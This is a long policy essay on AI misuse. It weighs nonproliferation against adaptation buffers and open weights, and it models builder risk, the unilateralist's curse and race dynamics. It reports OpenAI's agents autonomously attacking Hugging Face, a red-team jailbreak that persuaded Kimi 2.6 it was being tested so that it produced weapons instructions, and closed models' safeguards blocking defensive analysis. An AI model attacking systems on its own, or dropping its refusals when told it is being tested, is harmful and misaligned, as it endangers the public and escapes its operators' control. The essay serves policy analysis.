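Nonproliferation policies try to limit who can obtain a dangerous technology. This gets harder every year for AI, because the cost of matching a capability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2020. By one estimate, the computing cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price, and by 2024 about 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3.

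In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb kept falling. At first, inspectors could watch large uranium stocks and a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. She thinks AI is moving in this direction, because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

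Toner accepts that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon, that terrorists would try, and that a single attack could kill thousands or even millions of people. She rejects only the conclusion that the answer must be strict, indefinite limits on access. She also disagrees with open-source advocates who show that such limits would fail but offer no alternative, because showing this does nothing to prevent the attacks.

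### The adaptation buffer

Toner would instead use what she calls an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but attackers can't do it yet. The buffer begins when researchers can clearly forecast a capability and ends when it is widely available. If, to use invented numbers, researchers see a capability coming six months before any model has it, and an open-weight model matches the first closed one nine months later, defenders have fifteen months to prepare.

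Better forecasts would make the buffer start earlier. AI companies already run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task such as making a biological weapon. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. She also supports delaying the release of open-weight models, which makes the buffer end later.

This puts her quite close to some of the people she argues with. When she presses supporters of nonproliferation, she often finds that they want to delay open releases by only a year or two, and that they worry about AI taking control at least as much as about terrorists. Amodei also hopes to gain a year or two, but he would use it mainly to make AI itself safer. Toner would use it to protect likely targets, which would help even against builders who ignored his researchers' findings.

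### What to do in the interval

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to decide what to protect and how. They divide the path from an AI capability to serious harm into five steps: a developer creates the capability, it spreads to more users, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Compute caps and delayed releases act on the first two steps. Adaptation, as they define it, takes those two as given and acts on the other three.

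| Type of adaptation | What it does | Examples for cyberattacks on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes dangerous use harder or more costly | Agreements between countries to trace and prosecute attackers; better detection of intruders |
| Defence | Stops dangerous use from causing the initial harm | AI that finds and patches flaws; networks for sharing warnings |
| Remedy | Limits the damage afterwards | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the power grid; compensation |

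Suppose a new frontier model can find and exploit flaws in the software that hospitals use for patient records, and an open-weight model will match it in nine months. The software's maker could get early access to the frontier model, use it to search its own code, and fix the flaws before criminals have an equally capable model. The health ministry could warn hospitals, pay for technicians to install the fixes, and rehearse what to do if the records are lost anyway.

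The fixes protect a hospital only after someone installs them. If the software's maker needs two months to produce them and a hospital needs another year to install them, the hospital will be exposed for five months after the open-weight model appears. Attackers can also study a published patch to find the flaw it repairs. According to Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), many hospitals and city halls can't afford full-time security staff to install updates and configure systems properly. So most of the work of protecting such targets during the interval is ordinary computer maintenance, and much of the cost is wages.

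Bernardi and colleagues present their measures as illustrations and don't claim they would be enough. They point out that it took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the harm. Toner admits a buffer may be too short or the necessary changes too difficult. A buffer could also end without warning if somebody found a technique that made models already in circulation much better at hacking. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". She still thinks preparing is a better use of effort than trying to restrict access permanently.

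### The case against restricting access

Toner would keep some restrictions for a while. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers should reject nonproliferation. They expect AI to follow much the same pattern as earlier technologies such as electricity, and they think restrictions would make its risks worse in the long run.

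Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions on access to AI models wouldn't hold, partly because many organisations have already published their code, data and training methods, and criminals can ignore a licensing rule. They also argue that restrictions would make society more fragile. If public safety depends on keeping a model in a few companies' hands, one theft of its weights can defeat the policy and leave society unprepared for what follows. If many businesses rely on the same model, a flaw in it affects all of them. In the 2000s, for example, worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to another) spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees can study those models closely enough for safety research.

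Their alternative is resilience, society's ability to absorb a shock and keep functioning. Many of their recommendations, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, should also appeal to people who fear superintelligence. But they also want to promote competition and open-weight releases, which they acknowledge could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course, but no one can recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report that looks for a middle path between open and closed AI, treats this as a central problem.

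In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that nonproliferation can provide a delay of a few months at most, since open-weight models closely follow closed ones and many people can use frontier models through their providers. Permanent restrictions would therefore have to cover open-weight releases and perhaps ordinary customers' access to capable models. They worry that a government with that much control over AI would ask for similar powers over the next technology. They recall that the United States once restricted exports of encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later abandoned those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

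People who think wide access can be managed cite fuzzers, programs that search for flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. For years, fuzzers have worked at a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them, including criminals, yet they became mainly defensive tools. Defenders paid for much of the work on them and have deeper access to the systems they are testing.

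This is a useful precedent, although a fuzzer typically detects only that a program has crashed, and a skilled person then has to work out how to exploit the flaw. An AI agent may be able to do that too, and then carry out the attack. Kapoor and Narayanan also say that earlier transitions were painful. When malicious software first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

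Kapoor and Narayanan's own account of how technology spreads raises a bigger difficulty. They expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations have to buy products, rearrange their work and deal with regulation. They acknowledge that attackers don't face these delays, but the delays do affect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan think are at real risk. They describe Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to an Anthropic model to look for flaws in important software, as "important but insufficient". They want AI-assisted security testing for the neglected institutions too, and rewards for experts who find flaws in their systems. This would take new laws, funding and cooperation between agencies, and they say the American federal government isn't known for being good at such things.

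### Open weights for defenders

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open-weight models. As CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the companies acknowledged that these models carry "real and distinct risks". But they argued that the models help more people find and repair flaws, and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

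Anthropic didn't sign. Days later, Amodei published a blog post disputing the claim that open weights help people build safeguards. He thought open weights were at least as likely to make that work harder. Both sides had a commercial interest, since Nvidia makes the chips on which people run open-weight models and Anthropic charges for access to closed ones.

The companies could point to a recent example. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that month, Hugging Face staff tried to use closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, to work out how the attack operated from what it left behind. A request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to carry one out, and the models' safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face then turned to open-weight models to help with the investigation.

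A provider could fix this problem by exempting security teams whose identity it had checked. But a team would have to arrange the exemption before an attack or wait for approval during one, and the provider could still refuse. With an open-weight model, Hugging Face didn't need anyone's permission. Its experience is good evidence that defenders benefit from having a capable model under their own control, but much weaker evidence that publishing weights helps defenders more than attackers, because the attackers here were another company's agents and didn't depend on open weights.

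Criminals can have the same independence. CBS News also reports that Mindgard, a company that helps organisations defend their AI systems, persuaded Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi 2.6 that it was running in an isolated test environment. The model then produced instructions for making bombs and the nerve agent sarin, and created an assistant with even fewer restrictions. The exercise took a week. Mindgard has a commercial interest in the subject, and wrong instructions can look as convincing as correct ones, so the exercise mainly shows that the model's refusals were unreliable. When Anthropic discovered that people were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported the accounts, but someone who runs Kimi on their own computer has no account for Moonshot to ban.

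### Chaos and concentrated power

Supporters of wide access also fear what a few very powerful builders might do. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about people using AI for their own ends, and think protecting against this often requires making powerful AI more widely available. If many companies, universities and governments have capable models, none of them can easily dominate the others.

Bengio also fears concentrated power over AI. In *National and International Security in an AGI Context*, Bengio (2024) described control of the technology as extraordinarily concentrated and asked whether this could threaten democracy. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he wrote that no single person, company or government should be able to abuse the power of advanced AI at everyone else's expense. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says that open weights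 help to share power and that his research group uses them for safety work. But he adds that once open-weight models have dangerous capabilities, nobody can prevent bad actors from using them.

Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, names three new kinds of catastrophic risk: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AI. A policy that reduces one of these risks can increase another. Publishing a powerful model's weights makes it harder for its developer to monopolise that power, but gives the model to small groups that want to cause destruction. If the developer keeps the weights secret, those groups have to find another model, but the developer keeps its advantage over everyone else.

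Bengio's answer is to manage the technology as a global public good. The coalition of governments he proposed in his 80,000 Hours interview would fit that aim, because its members could keep the most capable systems away from small groups without giving any single company or country sole control of them. Wiblin's worry that the members might join in oppressing everyone else would still apply.

Open weights may also be a weaker check on power than they seem. A newspaper and a large company can download the same model, but the company can run many more copies and has far more money to act on the results. Opponents of a powerful company or government have to keep up with it for years to hold it in check, while a terrorist needs to succeed only once, against a badly defended target. Open weights could therefore help people who want to cause chaos more than people who want to prevent domination.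 Giving strong models to several well-equipped universities and mid-sized countries might provide a better check while letting fewer weak actors have them.

### What has to be true about attack and defence

Adaptation buffers work only if defenders can use their head start to install protection that will keep working after attackers catch up. Defenders don't have to be able to beat equally equipped attackers on the day a capability first appears, but effective protection has to exist and be in place before the buffer ends. A buffer would only delay attacks that no preparation could stop.

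Immediate wide access requires stronger assumptions, because attackers and defenders would get the same model on the same day. Defenders would have to gain more from it than attackers, and gain it quickly enough, for every serious threat the model could assist with. A developer that publishes a general model to help security teams also publishes any information it contains about biological viruses. The developer could try to remove that information first, and Bernardi and colleagues say that such removal can be harder to undo than ordinary safeguards. But removal could also hinder students and scientists who are trying to fight disease, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to it as another form of nonproliferation.

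Software is the most promising case for defenders. Windows on Theory argues that cybersecurity probably favours them in the long run. If writing code costs almost nothing, companies no longer have to choose between fixing flaws and adding features. AI might eventually make it practical to prove mathematically that complex, widely used programs meet their specifications, which is called formal verification. It could also do much of the tedious updating that hospitals neglect. But a proof about the software wouldn't stop attackers from tricking employees into handing over passwords.

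Biological attacks look harder to defend against, because the human body can't be patched the way software can. Toner's suggestions include better disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines that work against many pathogens, all of which take time and money to produce. Kapoor and Narayanan place more weight on the materials, specialised equipment and laboratory skill that an attacker still needs after obtaining the necessary information. Companies that make synthetic DNA can therefore screen their orders, and governments can track dangerous supplies. These defences also restrict access, but to materials instead of AI. They can keep working when models are widely available, as long as the materials remain harder to obtain than the models.

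Toner says her argument doesn't cover agents that act outside their operators' control, though some of the same protections would still help. A patched server is harder to break into whether a criminal sent the agent or the agent attacked on its own, as OpenAI's did in July. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many defences to work against both kinds of attack, and they regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, by which they mean the true risk might be zero. But they concede that nonproliferation may be necessary if future AI turns out to be a superintelligence.

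## How risk changes with the number of builders

Suppose *n* builders can each build a dangerous agent, and each independently has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The probability that none of them causes one that year is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one builder withdraws, this risk falls by *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

With *p* at 2 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the results are:

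| Builders | Risk of catastrophe in a year | Reduction if one builder withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 1.8 percentage points |
| 50 | 63.6% | 0.74 percentage points |
| 500 | 99.996% | Less than 0.0001 percentage points |

One laboratory's design choice can become irrelevant as the number of builders grows. A laboratory that builds Scientist AI instead of a dangerous agent removes about a fifth of the risk if it would have been one of five builders, and practically none if it would have been one of 500.

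When one builder withdraws, the total risk falls by that builder's own risk, *p*, multiplied by the probability that none of the others causes a catastrophe that year. A large number of builders does not by itself make this reduction negligible. If 500 builders each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 0.5 per cent, and one withdrawal would remove almost the full 1 in 100,000. A builder who says that restraint is pointless because others will go ahead is therefore assuming that the others will probably cause a catastrophe, which is a much stronger claim than that they will build agents.

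Risk accumulates over years as it does across builders. Five builders who each run a 2 per cent risk every year for ten years produce the same 63.6 per cent total risk as fifty builders do in one year. If one of the five stays out for the whole decade, the total falls to about 55 per cent, so lasting restraint by one of a few builders reduces risk much more than the yearly figure suggests.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the loss of control over AI as a hazard, meaning the chance per month that it happens if it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add over time and across builders. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which is a probability of 1 − *e*^(−0.12), or about 11 per cent. If the hazard stays constant, the average wait before control is lost is one divided by the hazard. With five builders at 2 per cent a year each, the average wait is about ten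 years, and one withdrawal adds two and a half years. With 500 builders, the average wait is 36 days, and one withdrawal adds less than two hours.

### Unequal builders and shared models

Real builders aren't equally dangerous. Suppose five leading developers each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, because they build the most capable agents, and a hundred smaller builders each have a 0.1 per cent chance. The total risk is about 47 per cent. It falls to about 9.5 per cent if the five abstain, although 95 per cent of the builders are still at work, but only to 41 per cent if the hundred abstain.

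These numbers support starting with the leading developers, as long as most of the risk comes from their most advanced systems. But that plan could become less effective as the number of small builders grows. With a thousand small builders instead of a hundred, the risk would be 63 per cent even if all five leaders abstained.

Builders' failures may not be independent, since many of them build on the same few models. Suppose fifty builders use five base models, ten to each. Each model has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that causes a catastrophe in a given year, and each builder has a separate 1 per cent chance of causing one through its own mistakes. Each builder's agent then has about a 2 per cent chance of being involved in a catastrophe. But the five models and fifty builders make only 55 independent chances of 1 per cent, so the total risk is 42 per cent, compared with 64 per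 cent if all fifty builders were fully independent. About 27 fully independent builders would produce the same 42 per cent risk, so the effective number of builders is about 27.

If one of the fifty builders withdraws, the risk falls by 0.6 percentage points. If the developer of a base model withdraws it and the ten builders who depended on it stop, the risk falls by almost 7 points. It falls by much less if the builders switch to another model.

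The lower total is also slightly misleading because it measures only the chance of at least one catastrophe. A flaw in a shared model could make ten builders' agents fail in the same week, which might be much harder to contain than one failure.

### The unilateralist's curse

So far each builder's chance of causing a catastrophe has been treated as fixed. But some catastrophes would start with a decision, such as publishing a model's weights, and the number of people able to make that decision affects how likely somebody is to get it wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this is true even if everybody has good intentions and nobody is biased.

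Suppose several companies have trained similar models, and publishing any one of them would do more harm than good. Each company will publish only if it believes the world would benefit. The true value of publication, *V*, is negative, but no company knows this. Each company's estimate is *V* plus a random error *d*, and the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

A company publishes if *V* + *d* is above zero, or equivalently if *d* is greater than −*V*. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no larger than *x*, a company makes this mistake with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). The probability that at least one of *n* companies publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or 1 − *F*(−*V*)ⁿ. This is the same formula as for independent builders, except that *p* is now the probability of an honest misjudgment.

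If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and *V* is −1, so that the harm is as large as a typical error, a single company publishes with probability 15.9 per cent. The probability that at least one company publishes is almost exactly 50 per cent with four companies, 58 per cent with five and 97 per cent with twenty.

Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, but its highest estimate tends to get further above it. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so earlier but hadn't. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

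Better judgment helps most when there are few builders. If the five companies halved the size of their typical error, the probability of a harmful release would fall from 58 to 11 per cent. If fifty companies had that smaller error, the probability would still be 68 per cent.

The curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block something good. Under MIRI's draft treaty, for example, either the United States or China could veto an exemption for a project such as Scientist AI. If the exemption were worth +1 to the world and both governments made errors the same size as those of the companies above, at least one of them would wrongly veto it 29 per cent of the time.

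### Deciding as a group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this situation who are acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, until the group as a whole is no longer too likely to act.

Bostrom and colleagues describe several ways to do this. The companies could share their evidence and reasoning before deciding, but the evidence may be dangerous to share, and people often still disagree afterwards. A company could also correct its own estimate by assuming that its decision makes the difference. That would mean every other company had considered the same question and declined, which is evidence that its own estimate is too high. The researchers calculate that if good and bad initiatives are equally common, each of four actors should go ahead only when its estimate of the initiative's value is above 1, rather than above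 zero.

In the numerical example, this stricter threshold cuts the chance that at least one of four companies publishes the harmful model from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. If publication were actually worth +1, the threshold would reduce the chance that at least one company published only slightly, from almost 100 per cent to 94 per cent.

The companies could also let a law, an institution or a majority vote decide, even if some of them disagreed with the decision. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this as "comply in action, defy in thought". With five companies, a majority vote would approve the harmful release only 3 per cent of the time, compared with a 58 per cent chance of release if each acted alone. A company that can't organise a vote can try to guess how one would go. In a precedent from biology, a large group of American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant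 DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in California the following February produced guidelines.

It matters who gets to vote. A vote among the companies able to build dangerous agents would exclude almost everybody whom the agents might harm. It would also exclude a laboratory that had refused to work on agents. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to carry out an initiative only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea.

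### Is acting alone usually good?

An obvious objection is that people who acted alone have often been right. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), admits that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and calls this embarrassing. Both versions discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't.

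*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis as examples of people who did good by acting alone. It argues that society already has plenty of ways to discourage such people. Society punishes dissenters and withholds money from them, and most people don't like to disagree with their friends. A general principle of conformity would slow progress even more. According to the essay, caution does make sense for things like weapons technology, but the dangers there are already well known, and altruists acting alone are a minor part of the problem.

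Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also accept that the curse may have done good in the past by counteracting too much deference to authority. The 2013 version suggests that humanity may have been lucky. If centuries of successful inventions all depended on whether science is generally beneficial, their success was closer to a single lucky outcome than to many independent ones.

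Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated activities and new technologies, and he says that future AI belongs to all three. The curse matters less in drug development. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on for further testing, because later stages exist to catch dangerous drugs. Markets even benefit from overly optimistic entrepreneurs, since most of their failures hurt few other people. Armstrong's view of AI seems right for open-weight releases, since no later stage of testing can correct a mistaken one.

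The 2013 version also warns that the principle could help powerful groups cooperate against everybody else. Society is better off, for example, if each member of a criminal cartel leaves as soon as it suits them. Critics of agreements among AI companies have a similar concern, which is a reason to give outsiders some say in those agreements.

A larger problem is that AI developers don't act only for the common good. Suppose publishing the model brings each company a private gain worth 1, in the same units as *V*. With *V* at −1, each company is now 50 per cent likely to publish, and the chance that at least one of five will is 97 per cent. If the private gain were greater than the harm to the world, even perfectly informed companies would publish. Sharing evidence can correct a mistake, but stopping a company that understands the harm and expects to profit anyway requires a law, a liability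 rule or some other way to change its incentives.

Bostrom and colleagues make two other assumptions that fit AI imperfectly. They assume that actors' errors are independent, but AI companies hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers, so their errors are probably correlated, which weakens the curse. They also assume that the value of an initiative doesn't depend on who carries it out, but it does if, as Anthropic argues, others would build powerful AI more dangerously.

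### A race to be first

Builders who want to win also react to one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

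A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind which team succeeds safely if *e* is 0, but thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. They think this is fairly realistic, because AI developers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

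If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the higher chance of winning raises its expected payoff by ε*se*/μ. But with probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and then the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. In equilibrium these two effects are equal, so *s* = μ/(*en*), capped at 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero once μ reaches *en*.

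Adding teams makes each one less careful because it is less likely to win, so it loses less by making its own AI unsafe. The following probabilities of disaster come from the paper's formulas for all three levels of information:

| Importance of skill and enmity | Teams | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
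| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| μ = 6, *e* = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| μ = 6, *e* = 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk, and teams could lower it by building trust, merging or agreeing to share the benefits. The race is safest when nobody knows any team's capability, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. But when μ and *e* are both low, the risk can be higher if each team knows only its own capability than if all teams know everyone's.

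When every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level, *s*, depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, because at that level the runner-up wouldn't gain enough from overtaking to justify cutting its own precautions. A large lead therefore lets the winner be careful, and Amodei makes a similar argument about the democracies' lead over China. More teams usually mean a smaller lead. When μ is 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five.

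If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks, while strong teams can be careful and still have a good chance of winning. A team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1. Additional teams make every team less careful, but they also make it less likely that the winner is weak. The second effect is larger when skill matters enough, and this is the only case in which more competitors make the race safer. In the table, the risk then falls from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent.

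The teams would usually prefer a safer race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff when all teams know each other's capabilities. With five teams, μ at 1 and *e* at 1, the payoff is about 0.03. If all five took full precautions, each would have a one in five chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.2, six times as much. But any team could then gain by taking fewer precautions while the others stayed careful.

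In the race model, the race ends when one team wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. An additional team affects the risk only by changing who wins and how careful the teams are. In the formula for independent builders, an additional builder adds another chance of catastrophe and doesn't affect how the others behave. If several builders can produce dangerous agents, one after another, an additional builder would both add a chance of catastrophe and change how the others behave, and the race model would leave out much of the danger from those who finish later.

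More recent models give less pessimistic results for races between two players. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers two countries that each choose between racing, which is 85 per cent safe, and pausing, which is completely safe. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Suppose the countries are evenly matched, but one that races while the other pauses has an 80 per cent chance of winning. If *W* is 0.2, each country expects 0.90 when both pause and 0.84 if it breaks the pause. If *W* is 0.8, each expects 0.60 when both pause and 0.72 if it breaks the pause.

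Even when *W* is 0.2, a country that expects its rival to race does slightly better by racing too. Pausing is in its interest only if it trusts its rival to pause, so self-interest could lead to either a moratorium or a race.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes two other recent models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that share the risk of a disaster, and find that the firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. They also find that a slower pace is harder to sustain when the firms' capabilities are hidden, presumably because neither firm can tell whether the other is keeping to it.

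That is consistent with the earlier result about ignorance, because nobody in the 2013 race has agreed to slow down, so knowing that a rival is close only encourages recklessness. Firms trying to keep to a slower pace need to see whether their rivals are doing the same. The outside evaluators that Amodei wants would therefore be most useful alongside an agreement. Without one, publishing how close the companies are could make the race worse.

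### Goods that need one success and goods that need everyone

A design for safe AI and a world without dangerous agents would both be public goods, since people could benefit from them without having helped to provide them. But the number of contributors affects these two goods in opposite ways.

Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good was the sum of everybody's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that this is often wrong. The amount of a best-shot good depends only on the largest contribution, and the amount of a weakest-link good depends only on the smallest. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* gives the example of asteroid defence, a best-shot good that one country could supply for everybody. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link good, because it required every country's cooperation. The last naturally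 occurring case was in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers there had failed to contain it, the disease might still exist.

Inventing a safe system is a best-shot good, meaning that one laboratory's success is enough even if all the others fail, provided they fail harmlessly. If each laboratory has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 per cent with five laboratories and over 99 per cent with fifty.

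Preventing anyone from building a dangerous agent is a weakest-link good, meaning that a single builder can undo the restraint of all the others. If each builder independently has a 99 per cent chance of keeping to an agreement, the chance that all of them do is 95 per cent with five builders, 61 per cent with fifty, and less than 1 per cent with 500. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the spread of AI systems that can assist with AI research makes a coordinated pause more difficult, because it lets more people do frontier development.

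The economist Scott Barrett writes in a chapter of *Cross-Cutting Issues* (International Task Force on Global Public Goods, 2006) that a country will probably provide a public good alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost, even though other countries benefit without paying. A rich government could easily decide that a safe AI design was worth several billion dollars to its own citizens.

It might also wait for somebody else to pay. Hirshleifer argued that people undersupply best-shot goods more than other public goods. Experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed that free riding is greatest for best-shot goods and least for weakest-link ones. Someone who contributes too little to a weakest-link good also reduces their own benefit.

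A builder who breaks an agreement on AI expects to gain profit or power. Barrett puts such problems in a separate category, mutual restraint, in which countries have to refrain from something that many of them would individually like to do. Nuclear non-proliferation is one example. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, applies his categories to a world in which governments develop superintelligence. It treats the technical work on safety as a best-shot problem and says that avoiding a dangerous race would take mutual restraint.

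Barrett also explains why such agreements are easier to enforce among a few countries. If the United States and Canada agree to clean up the Great Lakes, each can threaten to resume polluting if the other does. The threat is believable because neither would want to clean up alone. If one country in a large group breaks the agreement, the other members would all harm themselves by abandoning it in response, so that country may not believe they would.

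A treaty can also punish countries with trade sanctions. Anomaly's (2009) *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book of the same name, describes how the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, used them against countries that refused to comply. MIRI's plan to deny AI chips to non-members is similar. But Anomaly adds that the Montreal Protocol was also relatively cheap to obey, because industry had good substitutes for the chemicals it banned. A safe AI system as capable as the one Bengio hopes for could be a similar substitute and make an agreement on AI easier to obey.

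## What it costs to train a frontier-level model, and how many can pay

The calculations above used invented numbers of builders. The real number depends partly on the cost of training a model. Some people say frontier models are becoming so expensive that only a few companies will be able to afford them, while others say training is becoming so cheap that almost anybody will be able to do it.

Both claims are true because they are about different models. Each year's leading model usually costs more than the last, but matching an older model keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 24 times as much. That September, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, which took less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute but was much more capable. According to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually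 be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post by MIRI's Aaron Scher, GPT-4 scores 21.5 on an index of ten benchmarks and V3.2-Exp scores 65.9.

### The rising cost of the frontier

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from November 2026. The cost of training has grown more slowly, about 3.5-fold a year, mostly because chips have improved. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year.

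Earlier estimates of the rise in cost were lower. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found that the cost had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years, and they expected the largest models to cost over a billion dollars by 2027. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put the growth at 2.4 times a year and the cost of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars.

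Developers have increased compute partly by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have grown longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, presumably because a developer who waited could start with better chips and methods. If the trend continues, developers will reach that limit around 2027. They would then need even more chips to keep compute growing at the same rate.

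Outsiders know very little about the closed models of 2026. In July of that year, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would by then have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Growth may have been slower than that, since OpenAI released GPT-5 a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute.

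When a company doesn't disclose enough about a model's training, Epoch AI often estimates the compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores also depend on the compute they use while answering. The record-setting models since late 2024 have all been reasoning models, so the method can't be used for the models that matter most here.

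Cost estimates have the same gap. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive known training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. That is only about a doubling each year, but the chart omits runs whose cost outsiders can't estimate.

### The bill for the final run and for everything else

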